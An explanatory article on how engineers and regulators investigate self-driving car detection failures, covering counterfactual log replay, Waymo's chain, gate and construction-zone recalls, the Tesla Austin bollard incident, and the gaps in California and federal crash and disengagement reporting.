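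NHTSA's 2024 letters to Waymo can serve as a list of which records to keep. In *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), the agency asked for the hardware and software versions, video of each crash from 30 seconds before contact until the car had come to rest, and footage of any remote assistance. It also wanted renderings, synchronised with the video, of the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), it asked whether the car itself had detected the collision, whether it was in a degraded state, and how Waymo first learned of the incident. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds, so the recording starts well before any sensor could detect a tyre. A test team also needs the unfiltered lidar points and radar echoes, which it cannot recover from video.

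The operator's note should say what the object was, how far away it was when the operator saw it, and why they acted, because the sensors cannot record these things. A guess about the cause, such as "the radar filtered it out", can mislead the engineers. If it is safe, someone should also measure the object, because a beam 8 centimetres high and one 12 centimetres high can fall on different sides of a height threshold.

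### Replaying the scene without the driver's action

Engineers start by running the recording through the same software version that was in the car. The replay should match the car's own log up to the takeover. If it doesn't, the replay is too unreliable to show what would have happened without the takeover.

The recording after the takeover was made while the driver was braking, but the engineers want to know what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. If the object was stationary, they can still use the recording. Suppose the car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when the driver began braking 60 metres from the tyre, slowed at 7 metres per second squared, and stopped 31 metres short of it. At a steady 45 mph, a lidar that scans ten times a second completes a scan every 2 metres. The braking car recorded scans closer together, so the engineers can pick those about 2 metres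 apart and feed them to the software as if the car had kept its speed.

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared has to start about 40 metres before the tyre. The replay can then give these results:

| Steady detection in the replay | What the car would have done |
|---|---|
| From 70 m | Stopped in time; the driver acted first |
| From 35 m | Hit the tyre at about 17 mph (27 km/h) |
| None down to 31 m | Hit the tyre at 22 mph (35 km/h) or more |

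The selected scans differ slightly from what a car at a steady speed would have recorded. Braking dips the car's nose and shifts the lidar rows, so the engineers have to correct for the tilt. Radar closing speeds also change as the car slows. If the driver steered round the tyre, the sensors recorded it from a different angle, and the engineers may have to simulate the scene or stage it on a track.

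A pedestrian's movements are harder to replay because people react to the car. Someone may have stopped at the kerb because the driver braked. Because Elaine Herzberg's path in Tempe was uncertain, Volvo simulated 20 variations of it. Reporting a result such as "collision in 14 of 20 variations" is more honest than giving a single verdict.

### Assigning the cause

Engineers can then trace the object through the software, separately for each sensor, until the trace ends:

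| Where the trace ends | Cause | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| No lidar points, image contrast or radar echo from the object | Not sensed | Another sensor, a new position, or a speed limit |
| Raw data contain the object, but the final object list does not | Discarded | Detection, filtering, tracking or fusion software |
| The object is in the list, but the car hits it | Handled badly | Height estimate, prediction or path planning |

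A single miss can have several causes. With the tyre, the software may have discarded the radar echo as stationary and the lidar points as road surface, while the camera picked up no contrast. Fixing the lidar filter alone may be enough to prevent such a miss.

To check whether the planning software is also at fault, engineers can insert a perfect detection of the tyre into the replay. If the car still hits it, better detection alone will not help. Two recalls involved faults that more sensors would not have prevented. In Waymo's recall over flooded roads, cars detected the water and slowed but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on before it had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

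### Waymo's chains and gates

Waymo's cars ran into chains and gates for two years. The record of the repair is fairly detailed except on the cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filled in, the regulator had cited seven such collisions and Waymo reported nine more. None caused an injury.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2022 | Earliest of the seven collisions that NHTSA cited |
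| 13 May 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 7 November 2024 | Waymo releases the software that it later names as the remedy |
| 11 December 2024 | Latest of the nine collisions that Waymo added |
| 26 December 2024 | The whole fleet has the new software |
| 1 May 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 May 2025 | Waymo files the recall for 1,212 vehicles |

Waymo wrote that its internal safety processes had already identified these collisions as "an area for improvement" and that software updates were in progress when the investigation began. This is plausible because the company has the recordings and should notice its own collisions first. But Waymo mentions no interim measure in the form, such as keeping cars away from entrances that have chains. It may have seen no need for one because the speeds were low and no one was injured.

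Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the car responded. The cause field contains only "NR" (not reported). An engineer at another company therefore cannot tell whether to look for the same fault in the lidar filter or the path planner.

The word "or" may be accurate, because the collisions seem to have had different causes, as three federal crash reports republished by Platform Aeronaut illustrate. In *Report 30270-7308*, a Waymo reached an automatic gate in Los Angeles in February 2024 as it started to close, and the car's right side hit the gate at 8 mph. In *Report 30270-8357*, a car in Scottsdale, Arizona, slowed and steered away from a closing gate, which still struck its front right sensor. In *Report 30270-9561*, a Waymo in Los Angeles stopped for a closed gate arm in December 2024. The arm rose for another vehicle, and the Waymo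 then tried to drive on and hit the arm at 4 mph.

The cars in the last two cases detected the barrier but misjudged what it would do. A chain across a driveway poses a different problem, because it may return only a few isolated lidar points. A count of collisions by cause would have helped other test teams decide whether to practise with thin chains or moving gates. In June 2024, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the causes of each incident.

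Waymo wrote that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no figures in the form. The nine collisions that Waymo added happened within nine and a half months, or about one a month. If the software had changed nothing, there would be a 37 per cent chance of a month without a collision and a 5 per cent chance of three in a row. Three clean months would be good evidence that the software had helped. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 30 clean months at the same mileage, or fewer if the fleet grew. Replays and track tests give an answer sooner.

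NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action. It cited this recall, an earlier one over a collision with a utility pole, and its analysis of the data (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025).

### The Austin bollards

A passenger's video can make a cause look clearer than it is. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* describes a Model Y robotaxi that turned into a kerb extension closed to traffic by flexible plastic posts in August 2026. It had passengers aboard and nobody in the driving seat. The car stopped at the posts, inched forward, paused, then crept forward again and pushed through them. Nobody was hurt.

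The Driven's *Not quite impeccable* reports that people who watched the video think the car detected the posts and stopped for them, but could not reverse out. This is the simplest explanation, and it would make the crash a case of bad handling. But the cameras may have lost sight of the posts near the bumper, so that the software no longer detected anything to wait for. The software may also have predicted that the posts would bend. Or a remote worker may have moved the car, since Tesla's staff can drive a stuck car forward.

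Each explanation has a different fix: a reversing manoeuvre, a memory for objects that drop out of view, a stricter rule about posts, or better training for remote staff. Tesla's engineers could decide between the explanations by checking whether the posts were still in the object list when the car moved off, and whether anyone had sent the car a command. They would also have to explain why the car turned in at all, since Potter says the posts had been there since early 2024. The fix matters because a camera may not be able to tell a plastic post from a steel one.

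A few weeks earlier, Tesla's vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles. Even if that is correct, the true rate could be as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence. The claim also depends on what Tesla counts as notable. If a company does not count scraping a post as an incident, its engineers may never examine the recording.

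### Searching the fleet's logs

One tyre is rarely the only one, so the engineers should look for similar scenes. If they search the logs for tyres, they will find the ones that the software detected. To find misses, they need signs that do not depend on detection:

- the driver braked or swerved, but the log contains no object;
- the car's motion sensors recorded a bump, but the software recorded no collision;
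- another car in the fleet had detected an object at the same spot a few minutes earlier;
- newer software finds an object in an old recording where the previous version found none.

Two independent searches can also show how much both have overlooked. Suppose that drivers' notes lead to 12 missed tyres and that new software finds 20 in the same recordings, with 8 tyres on both lists. The notes thus caught 8 of the 20 tyres that the software found, or 40 per cent. If they caught the same share of all missed tyres, the total is

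12 × 20 / 8 = 30

The two searches together found 24, so about six remain. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same easy cases, such as large tyres in good light.

Inconsistent labels can also make a search miss relevant crashes. If staff file one crash under "fog", another under "poor visibility" and a third under "rear-end collision", a search for fog finds only the first. The labelling limits that Tesla admitted to NHTSA may have hidden crashes in fog and glare. In its second letter to Waymo, the agency asked which record systems the company had searched and with what criteria. Anyone who judges a test programme should ask the same, because "we found no similar cases" means little without the search terms.

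A thorough search can show that a problem is larger than it first appeared. The Waymo investigation began with 22 reports. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* states that NHTSA had counted 367 by the end, including 109 that involved crashes and one that involved an injury. Of the 31 incidents on the list that the agency sent Waymo in May 2024, 11 came from posts on sites such as Reddit and YouTube, so a company should search social media too.

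### Restricting, fixing and retesting

While engineers look for the cause, a company can keep its cars away from the hazard. Waymo did this in spring 2026, but its first repair seems to have been too narrow. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures.

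On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Because all the cars run the same driving software, seven of them could make the same mistake in one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. A measure that works for planned closures may not help a car that has to recognise cones on the spot.

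Waymo told NHTSA that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. This is more specific than its explanation for the chains, although the "and/or" leaves unclear how much each fault contributed. The remedy addresses both by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority. The cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Slowing down unnecessarily does little harm, so the software can do it at a much lower probability than it would need for hard braking.

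Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, all its driverless cars had the update. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The form does not describe how Waymo retested them.

A sound retest starts with the recorded events, 13 in this case. The fix must pass them, but passing proves little because the developers used those scenes to write it. Before the developers start work, the team should therefore set aside some of the similar scenes from the fleet search, and later test the fix on those. It should then repeat the track tests, including those with over-drivable objects. One round may not be enough, as Tesla sent out six updates to Smart Summon during a single investigation.

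### Telling the people who work with the car

A US recall does not ensure that operators learn of the problem. In its forms for both the chain and the construction-zone recalls, Waymo wrote that it did not need to notify owners or dealers because it owns all the cars, and it did not mention telling test drivers or remote staff. A remote assistant who suggests a path through a car park entrance should know that the car may not detect a chain there.

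The company therefore has to do this itself, and it should not wait for the fix. Once the engineers know the cause, the company should add the object, the conditions and the software version to the briefing list. The entry should stay there until the new version has passed the retest and every car has it. During the seven weeks Waymo took to roll out its chain software, some of its cars may have had the fix while others did not. A crew that changes cars during a rollout needs to know which version it is supervising.

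Managers should also tell the driver who reported the tyre what the replay showed. If the car would have stopped, the driver needs to hear that braking was still right, or they may wait longer next time.

### California's disengagement reports

Outsiders see little of this work. For years, the best-known public record was the disengagement report that companies testing in California had to file annually. Under the former rule in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement occurred when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over.

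The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that companies had to report disengagements during testing but not for cars operating under a deployment permit. Waymo, which holds such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with the 9 million test miles that all companies reported in the year to November 2025.

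A low number of disengagements could also come from careless drivers. Suppose a car misses 5 of 100 tyres. A driver who brakes early for every tyre produces 100 disengagements. One who waits to see whether the car reacts produces five at most, and may hit some of the tyres. The safer driver therefore records at least 20 times as many disengagements with the same software. Replaying each takeover would have shown five misses in both cases.

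California dropped disengagement reports in new rules, which the California DMV announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful safety insights. Companies now report mileage, cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, hard braking, and system failures in which a test driver took over. A January draft of the rules (California DMV, 2026) also required applicants for a driverless permit to describe what contributed to each system failure and how they had fixed it.

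The change improves the record of known failures but may remove silent misses from it. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a car with no fault misses a tyre and the driver brakes for it, a company could reasonably classify the takeover as precautionary and leave it out of the record.

Hard-braking reports do not fill the gap, because a car that fails to detect a tyre does not brake for it. The reports cover roads with a limit of at least 35 mph, where a car in autonomous mode brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The company has to name the type of object that triggered the braking, which could reveal false alarms for drain covers or shadows. If a company changed its filter to discard more low objects, it would report less hard braking, but the extra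 misses might go unrecorded until a car hit something.

### Federal crash reports

The main federal record covers only crashes. Companies named in the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021, have to report certain crashes if the automation was active within the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out thresholds that depend on the level of automation. For a car at Level 3 or above, a company has to report even minor damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. For Level 2, it has to report only crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. A company therefore has to report a robotaxi that hits a chain at 6 mph, but not an owner's car that does the same on Autopilot.

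| Record | When a missed tyre enters it |
|---|---|
| California disengagement report, until 2026 | A test driver takes over for safety |
| California system-failure report, from 2026 | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction or degradation |
| California hard-braking report, from 2026 | Never, unless the car detects the tyre late and brakes hard |
| Federal report, Level 3 and above | The car hits the tyre and damages something |
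| Federal report, Level 2 | The crash is serious |

Commenters asked NHTSA to add near misses to its reporting order, but the agency declined because this would increase the reporting burden. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and not as a basis for comparing companies. That description is fair because the system has no mileage figures, but for low obstacles the warning comes only after a collision.

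A company also has to know about a crash before it can report it. Consumer Reports (2026) cites the two fatal Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from NTSB investigators a month later. It collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies that can monitor their cars to also identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which covers information from any source, including a social media post, but does not require companies to look for crashes.

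NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets companies ask the agency to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the description of the crash. Without the version, outsiders cannot check whether a fix worked. The public copy of the report on the Los Angeles gate-arm crash gives the month but not the day, so readers cannot tell whether it was the 11 December collision on Waymo's list, or whether the car already had the new software.

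The description is usually the only place where a company might mention what the car detected. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal complain that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of crashes involving FSD. They also criticise Tesla's own safety statistics, which count a crash only if FSD was active in the five seconds before it. If a driver takes over to swerve round a tyre, loses control and hits a barrier eight seconds later, the crash falls within NHTSA's window but not Tesla's.

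NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Adding a field for the distance at which the car first detected the object it hit would let outsiders distinguish many detection failures from bad decisions. Companies that keep their recordings can already work out that distance.
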